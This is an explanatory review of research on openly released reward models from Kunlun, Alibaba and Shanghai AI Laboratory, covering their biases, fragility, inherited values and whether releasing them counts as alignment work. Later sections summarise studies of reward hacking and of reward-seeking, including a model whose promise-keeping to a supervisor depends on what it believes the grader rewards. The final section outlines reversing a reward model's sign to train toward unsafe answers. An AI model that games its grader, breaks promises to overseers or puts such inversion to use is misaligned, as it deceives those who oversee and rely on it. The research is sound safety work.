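A reward model scores every answer, so an outsider can test every very short answer and see which ones score highest. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), a group based at the University of Oxford, did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* to find out how consistently reward models represent human values. They tested nine models from the top 20 on RewardBench in January 2025, plus the best model with 2 billion parameters. Three of the ten were Kunlun's, and none came from Alibaba or Shanghai AI Laboratory.

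Researchers asked each reward model, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma 2. They then sorted the tokens by score.

The rankings differed even between two models from the same outside developer. The one built on Gemma ranked forms of "love" highest, while the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave low scores to words for minority groups. In the Llama-based model, "homosexuals" had almost the lowest score in the vocabulary, below nearly all the code fragments, so the score didn't just reflect that the word was an odd answer to the question.

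The team compared the models with people using EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between two things, people or ideas taken from Wikipedia. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices among some 7,500 items. The team measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.29 between models and people and 0.55 between pairs of models. This means that a model and the website's users would order two randomly chosen items the same way about 65 per cent of the time, and two models would do so about 78 per cent of the time.

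Some of the gaps were large. People ranked "universe" first, but the models ranked it about 320th on average, and "Black people" fell from about 200th to about 6,600th. Christian and colleagues suspect that safety training caused this. If the names of minority groups appear mostly in rejected answers, a reward model may learn to give lower scores to the names themselves. They couldn't confirm this because developers document their training data poorly. Anyone could check it for at least the first Skywork models by counting these names in Kunlun's public dataset.

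The website's users don't represent the general public, and they saw pictures that the models did not. Single words are very different from the long answers that reward models score in training. The team did search for longer answers, but only on the small Gemma-based model, using a method that requires the weights because it uses the model's gradients. The team trained no language models, so it remains unclear how much a chatbot would pick up these rankings.

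### The claim that no major laboratory had released one

Christian and colleagues write in their introduction that "no major industry or nonprofit lab has openly released a reward model". Taken literally, this was wrong when they published it in June 2025. Nvidia had released one a year earlier, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Alibaba had followed in the summer of 2024, and the non-profit Ai2 had published one with Tülu 3.

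The sentence makes more sense in context. The team is explaining why so few people had studied reward models, and has just named Meta, Mistral and Google as companies behind the boom in open language models. Those companies had not released the reward models behind their chatbots. In the next sentence, the team credits RewardBench with encouraging new work in "academic and open-source communities". The team had tested three of Kunlun's models, so it evidently knew of the company's releases and probably did not count Kunlun as a major laboratory.

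The claim would have been accurate if it had covered only the reward models behind the leading American chatbots. Alibaba had also kept its general reward model private. In its next paper, the group dropped the claim and noted that open-weight reward models had become more available.

### Values inherited from the base model

In their next paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the difference between "love" and "freedom". They tested the same ten reward models again with 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They scored words from a list that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends".

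When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The difference was moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations. Both families favored communion words, but the Llama-based models did so less strongly. On average, their ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with five and none for the Gemma-based models.

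The team then looked at the language models themselves, before anyone had turned them into reward models. For each possible answer, they compared the probability that Gemma gives it (p) with the probability that Llama gives it (q):

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

A high score marks a word that Llama favours, and a negative score one that Gemma favours. The first factor keeps meaningless tokens from scoring highly. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 1 per cent and Llama gives it 40 per cent, the difference in logarithms is 3.7 and the score is 0.76. A meaningless token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a larger difference, 6.9, but its score is practically zero because both models are extremely unlikely to write it.

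Christian and colleagues made 21 such comparisons between Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, the largest with 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all of them, and the gap was generally wider for larger models.

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that the team trained itself. It trained a small Llama and a small Gemma with the same settings on Kunlun's cleaned dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, so any remaining difference had to come from the base model. The gap in values between the two narrowed early in training, stopped narrowing about a third of the way through, and never closed.

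With a second public dataset, the team needed roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the gap. But a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 favoured communion even more than the Gemma one, and it still differed from the others after 106,000 pairs.

A developer who chooses a base model therefore also chooses some of the reward model's values, probably without meaning to. This matters for Kunlun, which built its second generation on both Llama and Qwen, and for AI45Research, which built its safety models on Qwen. Training on Kunlun's 26 million pairs may have removed the inherited difference, but the Oxford group did not test those models. Two reward models from other developers still differed clearly after training on more than 630,000 pairs, but those developers had used a method designed to preserve more of the base model.

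The group tested only a few kinds of value, and the reward models it trained had 2 or 3 billion parameters. Even so, its finding about inheritance is more convincing than the earlier word rankings, because the training experiment isolates a cause.

### Social bias

In 2026 Gayane Ghazaryan and Esra Dönmez of the University of Stuttgart published *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, which examines whether reward models that do well on ordinary benchmarks also avoid socially undesirable answers. They tested 27 models, including models from all three organisations, and analysed five closely. Those five included InternLM2-7B-Reward and Kunlun's retrained 8-billion-parameter model, which they chose partly for its popularity.

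They turned existing tests of language models into pairs of answers. One test, StereoSet, follows a sentence such as "My professor is a Hispanic man" with two continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. The reward model scores both. The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the continuation that contradicts the stereotype, calculated from the published log-odds. An unbiased model would do so about 50 per cent of the time.

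| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Skywork 8B | InternLM2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% | 48% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% | 52% |
| Race | 976 | 57% | 67% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% | 67% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% | 59% |

Kunlun's model leans towards stereotypes about gender and professions and away from those about race, so it looks almost neutral overall. Of the 16 purpose-built reward models in the larger group, 12 clearly favoured gender stereotypes and none clearly avoided them.

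InternLM2-7B-Reward avoids stereotypes more often, but apparently with some loss of relevance. When the alternative to a stereotype was an irrelevant sentence such as "The knee was bruised", it scored the irrelevant sentence higher 56 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for Kunlun's model. A developer who used the InternLM model to pick the best of several answers might therefore get inoffensive but irrelevant answers.

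However, this result depends heavily on the wording. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an instruction to continue the text with one more sentence, the InternLM model chose the irrelevant sentence only 13 per cent of the time. It also began to lean slightly towards stereotypes overall. Reward models normally score replies to requests, so the version with an instruction is probably closer to real use.

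A second test, WinoGender, changes only the pronoun in sentences about people at work. Kunlun's model scored the male version higher 73 per cent of the time, or 61 per cent with an added instruction. InternLM's scored the female version higher 60 per cent of the time. A team that used only one of these models might assume that reward models in general favour the same gender.

The results on safety were better. Kunlun's 8-billion-parameter model had the best result of the five. Across 1,183 risky prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, it scored the safe answer above the unsafe one 92 per cent of the time. It was weakest on discrimination, at 86 per cent. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 88 per cent, but the 20-billion-parameter version scored only 71. Alibaba's WorldPM-72B scored 75 per cent, which is less worrying than it looks because Qwen recommends training it further before use.

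All the tests are in English and reflect the norms of the people who wrote them. The researchers also did not train a language model with any of the reward models. Developers can still act on the findings now by checking each kind of bias separately instead of relying on an average.

### Small changes and hedged answers

A typing mistake in the prompt should not weaken a reward model's preference for the better answer. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 26 models, including six from Kunlun and three from InternLM. It used ten kinds of change that should not affect which answer is better. Five altered the prompt, for example by adding typing errors or a random web link at the end. The other five altered the answers by lengthening, reformatting or translating them, or by rewording them with synonyms.

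For each preference pair, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate the model's confidence in the better answer before and after the change. They then divided the average drop in confidence by the standard deviation of the drops to get an effect size. For example, an average drop of 5 percentage points with a standard deviation of 10 points would give an effect size of 0.5. To test whether chance could explain the result, they randomly flipped the signs of the drops many times and counted how often this produced an effect as large as the real one.

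By the researchers' count, 21 of the 26 models failed on ordinary chat questions. Kunlun's models ranged from among the best to the worst. Its two 27-billion-parameter models, built on Gemma, showed no significant drop for any of the ten changes. Its first 8-billion-parameter model, built on Llama, dropped significantly for eight of them, and Shanghai AI Lab's InternLM2-7B-Reward did for seven. In Kunlun's second generation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version had trouble with six changes and the Qwen version with only two. Kunlun prepared both models' training data the same way, so the base model again seems to matter.

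Synonyms and translation caused the most problems. The synonym results are harder to justify, since lower confidence in a translated answer isn't always a fault. Someone who asks a question in English will usually want the reply in English.

Zang and colleagues also tested whether these weaknesses affect training. With each of ten reward models, they trained one language model normally and another with altered prompts and answers, then had GPT-5 compare the two. The more fragile the reward model was, the worse the second language model did (a rank correlation of −0.88). Ten models is a small sample, but this is more direct evidence of practical harm than the word rankings or the stereotype tests. The researchers disclose past or present ties to some of the developers, but the results show no obvious favouritism towards InternLM, whose models did poorly.

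Fein, Lamparth and colleagues at Stanford (2026) found faults in how reward models treat caution and length, and then tried to repair them. In *One Bias After Another*, they tested three second-generation Skywork models, one from Ai2 and an older one from the volunteer project OpenAssistant. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same wrong answer with a warning. Training a chatbot with such a model could teach it to state uncertain answers confidently.

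Several of the newer models also sometimes scored a shorter, wrong solution to a school mathematics problem above a correct but wordy one. Fein and colleagues think the models' developers overcorrected. Older reward models scored long answers too highly, and the data that developers selected to remove this bias seems to have reversed it.

The repair uses the model's activations. The researchers average the activations for hedged answers, subtract the average for direct ones, and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction, p, that represents hedging. They then remove that direction from the activations h of any new answer before the model turns them into a score:

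h_new = h − (p · h) p

The term p · h measures how far h points along p, so the subtraction removes that part of h and leaves the rest unchanged. The method reduced hedging and length biases with no significant loss on RewardBench 2. It didn't work well for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Outsiders could not have done this with a service that returned only scores.

### Recovering what a reward model teaches

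All of these researchers had to decide in advance what to look for. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) tried to find a reward model's hidden goals without a prepared list. They trained a language model with the reward model and saved copies along the way. Another language model then described how the answers had changed, in phrases such as "increase response length". The program kept the description that best accounted for the scores, then repeated the process on the answers that were still explained worst. The result is a short list of weighted goals.

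The researchers tested reward models including a 3-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2. To check their list of discovered goals, they trained a new language model on those goals alone and scored it with the original reward model. The new model earned more than 90 per cent of the score of a language model trained the normal way.

That is a good match, but the average could hide a rare and dangerous goal. If a reward model favoured harmful advice in one conversation in a thousand, leaving that goal off the list would hardly change the average. The team did find a worrying goal in another reward model, a small one built on OpenAI's old GPT-2 and unconnected with the three Chinese organisations. It was meant to encourage helpfulness, but it also taught a chatbot to discuss illegal or unethical acts more freely. The method flagged a harmful goal in 59 per cent of 34 trials.

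### Would other open models have served as well?

Researchers could probably have run many of these experiments without the reward models from Kunlun, Shanghai AI Lab and Alibaba. They had ArmoRM, Ai2's models and others to choose from, and most of the methods work on any reward model with open weights. Even the inheritance experiment did not depend on Kunlun's data, since the Oxford group got much the same result with the other dataset.

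But some of the alternatives also depend on Kunlun's releases. According to *SteerRM* (2026), a project on removing bias from reward models, the developers of URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B fine-tuned it from a Skywork model. Christian and colleagues report that the makers of another series in their sample trained it partly on Skywork data. So of the ten models in the Oxford studies, three are Kunlun's own and at least three more were built using its models or data. This makes Kunlun's contribution larger, but it also means that the ten models provide fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence.

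Kunlun's second generation would be harder to replace because its eight models came from one training process, so researchers can change the base model while keeping much else the same. Fein and colleagues chose three of them for this reason. Shanghai AI Lab's InternLM2-7B-Reward added variety to the Stuttgart analysis because the lab built its own base model. Alibaba's reward models contributed least. Of these studies, only the Stuttgart analysis tested an Alibaba model, and it did not examine that model closely.

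Researchers have also used Kunlun's public data to build reward models for their own experiments. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), another project on removing bias, started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma trained on the cleaned Skywork dataset. The model averaged 66.9 on RM-Bench, which tests whether an attractive style distracts a reward model from the content. Kunlun's own Gemma model, which is three times the size, averaged 67.6. Researchers who want to change the training itself gain more from such data than from finished weights.

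### Did the developers act on the findings?

There is little sign that the labs have responded to safety researchers' findings. Kunlun has not released a major reward model since July 2025, and most of the studies appeared in 2026. Its second generation came out only weeks after the first Oxford paper and had been in preparation for months, so it can't have been a response. InternLM's conventional reward models date from 2024.

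Kunlun had, however, worked on a weakness that other researchers had measured. In the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, its retrained 8-billion-parameter model of 2024 scored 49.3, about the same as guessing. Liu and colleagues report 86.5 for the main second-generation model. Outside tests can apparently influence a developer, at least when they are benchmarks on which it can report a better score. Kunlun does not yet have a similar reason to fix the gender stereotypes or the penalty for hedging.

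Publishing a reward model's weights doesn't fix its flaws, and people can keep training with it for years. The old 8-billion-parameter Skywork model is still popular, so its flaws could reach many language models. A private version would probably have had the same flaws, but only Kunlun could have looked for them.

Whether the findings apply to the private reward models behind leading chatbots is less certain. Those models are probably larger, and their developers can afford far more human labels, which might remove some of the inherited values. But the gap between Llama and Gemma grew with size, so larger models are not necessarily more neutral. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could run the same tests on their own reward models and publish the results without releasing any weights.

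## Whether releasing a reward model counts as alignment work

The developers built most of these reward models to improve chat or mathematics scores, but outside researchers have used them to find flaws. Whether the releases count as alignment work depends partly on an older argument about RLHF. Some researchers regard every reward model as an alignment tool. Others think RLHF mostly makes products pleasant to use and does little to prevent the failures that worry them most, such as an AI system deceiving its developers or escaping their control.

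### Reward models as carriers of human preferences

In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed reward modelling as a way to make AI agents act as their users intend. A reward model would learn from people what they want, and reinforcement learning would train the agent to achieve it. This relies on results being easier to judge than to produce. Where people can't judge a result unaided, Leike and colleagues suggested giving them AI assistants trained in the same way.

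Calling every reward model an alignment tool because it is designed to transfer human preferences to another system makes the category too broad. Qwen2.5-Math-RM encodes a preference for correct solutions, but training with it mostly makes a model better at math. If people prefer more capable assistants, then training on their preferences is partly training for capability.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to early 2021, defended it more modestly in 2023. He saw it as a basic solution researchers had to build before they could work productively on harder problems. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, need many of the same technical parts. Without a working version, researchers could only guess which of the predicted failures would occur.

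Critics objected that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable, and so speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems. Christiano answered that training on good example answers works nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF eventually. He guessed that his years at OpenAI, including early work on training language models, had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. One critic, Oliver Habryka, thought RLHF was the main reason for ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment. Christiano thought ChatGPT's being easy for ordinary people to talk to mattered more.

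Later experiments count against Christiano's claim about example answers, at least for chat. In the Princeton test, reinforcement learning with a Skywork reward model greatly improved the chat scores of language models that had already been trained on examples. But he seems right that RLHF would have spread anyway. It was standard practice before any of the three Chinese organisations released a reward model, so their releases can't have done much to start its spread.

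Even Christiano, one of RLHF's best-known defenders, did not claim that improving RLHF is automatically alignment work. He wanted such research to address important failures, such as very rare but disastrous mistakes, answers that people can't easily check, or models that have information but don't report it. It would take a further argument to show that most of the Chinese releases meet that standard.

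### The failures a reward model may not reach

In 2023, Stephen Casper and colleagues surveyed the problems with RLHF. They thought better data or training could fix some, but they called others fundamental. For instance, people can't reliably judge difficult work, and a single reward function can't represent a society whose members disagree. A reward model also judges how an answer looks, so a policy model that hid its real aims behind good answers would earn the same score as an honest one.

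A group at Fudan University has since put this more formally. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define a "proxy gap" for a prompt x and an answer y:

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

Here r* is what the developers want and r̃ is the reward they can measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward model gives both a valid proof and a convincing fake a 2, while their true values are 2 and −1. The gap is 0 for the proof and −3 for the fake. Both earn the same reward in training, so if the fake is easier to produce, the policy model will tend to drift towards it. Wang and colleagues argue that such shortcuts can grow into a general tendency to game whatever scores the model's output.

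Shihan Dou, Tao Gui and Xuanjing Huang co-wrote the survey and also worked on POLAR, so people who build open reward models share much of the critics' diagnosis. They also apply it to verifiable rewards, since checking the final number doesn't distinguish a sound solution from a lucky guess.

None of this makes reward models useless, nor did Casper and colleagues say so. They wanted developers to combine RLHF with other safeguards and to disclose more about their training so that outsiders could look for risks. A critic of RLHF can therefore consistently welcome a published reward model, but would probably be even happier to see the preference pairs and annotation instructions, which the Chinese developers have mostly kept private.

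### The safetywashing test

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace these verbal arguments with measurement. Safetywashing is their word for presenting a capability gain as progress on safety. To find where this could happen, they tested whether scores on popular safety benchmarks rise with general ability.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics and medicine. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, reduced these to one capability score per model, which captured 70.8 per cent of the variation. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

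ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. (This version of the formula assumes no ties.) Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety benchmark. Four of them are out by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80 per cent. A developer could climb that safety benchmark just by training a bigger model.

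Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences correlated almost as strongly with capability, at 78.7 per cent for MT-Bench and 62.1 per cent for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40 per cent as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average.

This matters for Kunlun's training test, which relied partly on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard was designed to predict Chatbot Arena rankings. Gains on these benchmarks mean only that people would probably like the trained models more.

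However, the test compares different models, so it can't show what happens when a developer trains one model with a reward model. Larger models are better at nearly everything, so we would expect a high correlation even if preference training did something other than add ability. In one Princeton run, Llama's chat score rose a lot while its general knowledge got worse. Preference training seems to change how a model uses the ability it has, which is close to what defenders of alignment research mean when they distinguish aiming a system from strengthening it.

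But a model can be trained well toward the wrong goal. Ren and colleagues describe a worry that "alignment" has become business alignment, in which models learn to satisfy preferences about coding, summaries and copy-editing. Kunlun's first dataset largely fits that description, since only a small share of its pairs concern safety.

The Center for AI Safety, where Ren and several co-authors work, follows a stricter rule. According to the guiding principles in its *Research Projects*, it does not pursue research that improves safety by raising a model's general capabilities. The rule makes sense for a charity with limited money that wants to do what companies won't. It works less well as a definition of alignment work, because some improvements, such as stopping a model from inventing facts, make the model both safer and easier to sell.

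Kunlun can't really be accused of safetywashing its reward models, because it hardly claimed that they make AI safer.

### Learning to please the grader

The critics' most serious charge is that training on rewards could fail to reduce deception, or even encourage it. In 2023 this was mostly theory. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, has since measured something close to it.

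A model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to help its user usually behave the same, because graders mostly reward helpful behaviour. The researchers therefore set the two against each other. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks according to which the grader likes a certain coding style and the developer likes the opposite one. A second copy got the same material with the preferences swapped. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies use the style:

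grader gap = rate when the grader wants it − rate when the developer wants it

If the first copy used the style in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed neither the grader nor the developer would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed the developer would have a negative gap.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on, while gaps between other parties, such as the user and the developer, stayed fairly flat. In one honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could only finish its task by breaking the promise. The late version's decision whether to keep the promise depended far more on what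 it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did.

The method also passed a check on gpt-oss-120b, an open model that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. The trained model's average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

A better reward model may not be enough for alignment, because a reward-seeking model may behave well only while it believes something is scoring it. Højmark and colleagues point out that even a perfect grader would not rule this out. This possibility also weakens good safety scores as evidence, including SafeWork-R1's.

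This finding is not specific to preference-based reward models, though, because the invented documents described graders for verifiable rewards and the o3 run did not test RLHF on human preferences. Replacing reward models with fixed checks might not help. Christiano had also argued that working systems would make such failures available for study, and this experiment is a good example. Outsiders could try it themselves by training a language model with Skywork-Reward-V2 or POLAR, saving versions along the way and measuring the gap in each. An open release makes this easier because they need a reward model they can run.

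### How people count safety research

People who count safety papers have to settle the dispute when they decide what to include. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows AI safety in China, defines alignment broadly as controlling the propensities of AI systems and making their actions beneficial to society. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced AI, with alignment the largest category. It also wrote that Chinese alignment work had moved "beyond improvements to" RLHF, to topics such as groups of AI agents. So Concordia seems to regard better RLHF as alignment work, but as an early and rather basic kind.

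The total has since grown to 57 papers for April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to Concordia's July 2026 report. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote roughly one in ten, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). These totals don't separate papers on preference training from the rest. A stricter definition that excluded those papers would erase the increase only if they made up at least 21 of the 57, or more if some of the earlier 36 were also about preference training. The growth is therefore probably real, though its size depends on the definition.

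Whether releasing these reward models counts as alignment work depends heavily on the definition. The next table counts the twelve main releases or groups of releases since 2024 under three rules. The first row adds up to 13 because one entry belongs to both Kunlun and Alibaba.

| What counts as alignment work | Kunlun Tech | Alibaba | Shanghai AI Laboratory | All releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
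| Any reward model | 4 | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| Any except those that only score solutions to problems | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Only those built mainly to judge safety, values or truthfulness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Anyone who says that Chinese developers have published a lot of alignment tools, or almost none, may simply be using a different row.

Counts of Western research have the same weakness. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which covers generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, puts 255 of 1,272 corporate papers (20 per cent) under safety and reliability, compared with 438 of 3,140 academic papers (14 per cent). The corporate papers are concentrated in alignment and testing. If a stricter reader moved 78 of them to product development and left the academic papers alone, companies would no longer have the higher share.

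Paper counts also miss releases that come without a paper. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a survey of three leading Western developers, leaves out research that companies publish in other forms. It puts each paper in the single category that fits best, so a paper on a general reward model with a chapter on safety would appear either as safety research or not at all. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, avoids some of these problems by grading whole companies in its AI Safety Index. But a company's grade covers much more than research, so it is little help in judging whether a particular release was useful.

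Alibaba treats preference training as a safety measure. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, summarised a 2025 report by the company and a Chinese standards institute that lists direct preference optimisation among its safety techniques. This method trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The pairs reflect Chinese regulations and culture, and Concordia noted that most of the report's measures were about complying with local rules and that it did not discuss catastrophic risks. Even if preference training counts as safety work, Alibaba's published reward models may not, since they mostly cover mathematics and general preferences.

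Calling preference training "alignment" would not raise a company's count of published safety tests. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba but not Kunlun. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine had one by launch. The companies may have run tests privately, so the count measures disclosure and not how careful they were.

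### Four tests for a release

Much of the disagreement goes away if one separates four questions: what the developer was trying to do, what the release contains, what it has measurably changed in other AI systems, and what other people have done with it. The table applies these questions to four releases and covers only contributions to alignment.

| Release | Developer's intent | Content | Measured effect | Use by others |
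|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Weak: a better general reward model, with safety as one strength of five | Partial: eight sets of weights that judge safety among other things, but no preference pairs | Not shown: better chat, no safety test of a trained model | Good: studies of bias, fragility and hidden goals |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM | None apparent: better mathematics | None: scores solutions | Capability only | No notable safety research |
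| POLAR | Weak: a more general method, with less reward hacking as an advantage | Partial: weights, a base version and fine-tuning code | Not shown: better chat, no safety tests | Little so far |
| SafeWork reward models | Strong: safety, values and factual knowledge | Strong: a separate judge for each | Promising: large safety gains, but from the whole training programme | Little known |

None of the four does well on every test. Even the SafeWork models, which have the strongest case on three of the tests, seem to lack outside users, and one of their better results comes from FLAMES, a benchmark that Shanghai AI Laboratory made itself. Skywork-Reward-V2 has a weaker case on intent and content, but researchers have learned more from it.

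POLAR is the hardest to classify. A method that reduced reward hacking would contribute to alignment whatever its makers intended, but InternLM's evidence is mostly better scores on ordinary benchmarks. An outside group could plant a flaw in the reward, as the Princeton researchers did with Skywork, and compare how quickly policy models exploit it. If they exploited it more slowly with POLAR, the case for counting POLAR as alignment work would be considerably stronger.

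Under the last test, Skywork-Reward-V2 gets credit because researchers had access to it, which let Fein and colleagues repair some of its faults as well as find them. Finding faults alone wouldn't be enough, or any faulty product that people study would count as alignment work. The access is a real but modest contribution, and Kunlun probably didn't plan it.

### Why a marketing motive does not settle the question

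Kunlun most likely wanted attention, which matters for the first test but very little for the other three. The weights would be just as useful to a safety researcher if Kunlun had released them out of concern for humanity. Good intentions also don't guarantee results. AI45Research set out to improve safety, but its models could still have blind spots that nobody has looked for.

A developer's motive helps predict what it will do next, but it is no reason to discount the alignment tools the developer has already released. A company that wants attention has little incentive to pay for a safety experiment that won't earn it a ranking, so relying on it for a steady supply of such tools would be a mistake.

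### Training towards bad ends

Anyone with a reward model's weights can also use it backwards, by putting a minus sign in front of the score so that training favours the answers the model was meant to discourage. Models that are better at recognising harm generally work better in reverse too. Kunlun's popular 8-billion-parameter model of 2024 ranked 92 per cent of the Stuttgart group's risky pairs correctly, so with the sign reversed it would pick the unsafe answer in the same 92 per cent. The SafeWork safety model would be even more convenient, because it labels unsafe answers as a separate category.

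Releasing a reward model probably adds little danger for now. Someone who wants a harmful chatbot can fine-tune an open language model on a fairly small set of harmful examples, which is often enough to stop it refusing. This takes less compute than reinforcement learning and needs no reward model. A reward model also can't supply dangerous knowledge that the language model lacks. The danger could grow if someone published a reward model that could accurately judge answers about, say, biological weapons, since it could be used to train a language model towards answers that work.

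People also disagree about which goals are bad. FLAMES tests for Chinese values such as harmony as well as for harmlessness, and a government could use a values model, without reversing it, to train chatbots that avoid political criticism. Outsiders can at least inspect a published model for such preferences.

Licences offer little protection against misuse. In their 2025 report, Alibaba and the standards institute suggested that open-source AI might need stricter limits on use than ordinary open-source software, but Kunlun dropped its own security conditions in the second generation of its reward models. Stricter terms might restrain a company with a reputation to lose, but someone training a chatbot to help with crimes would ignore them.
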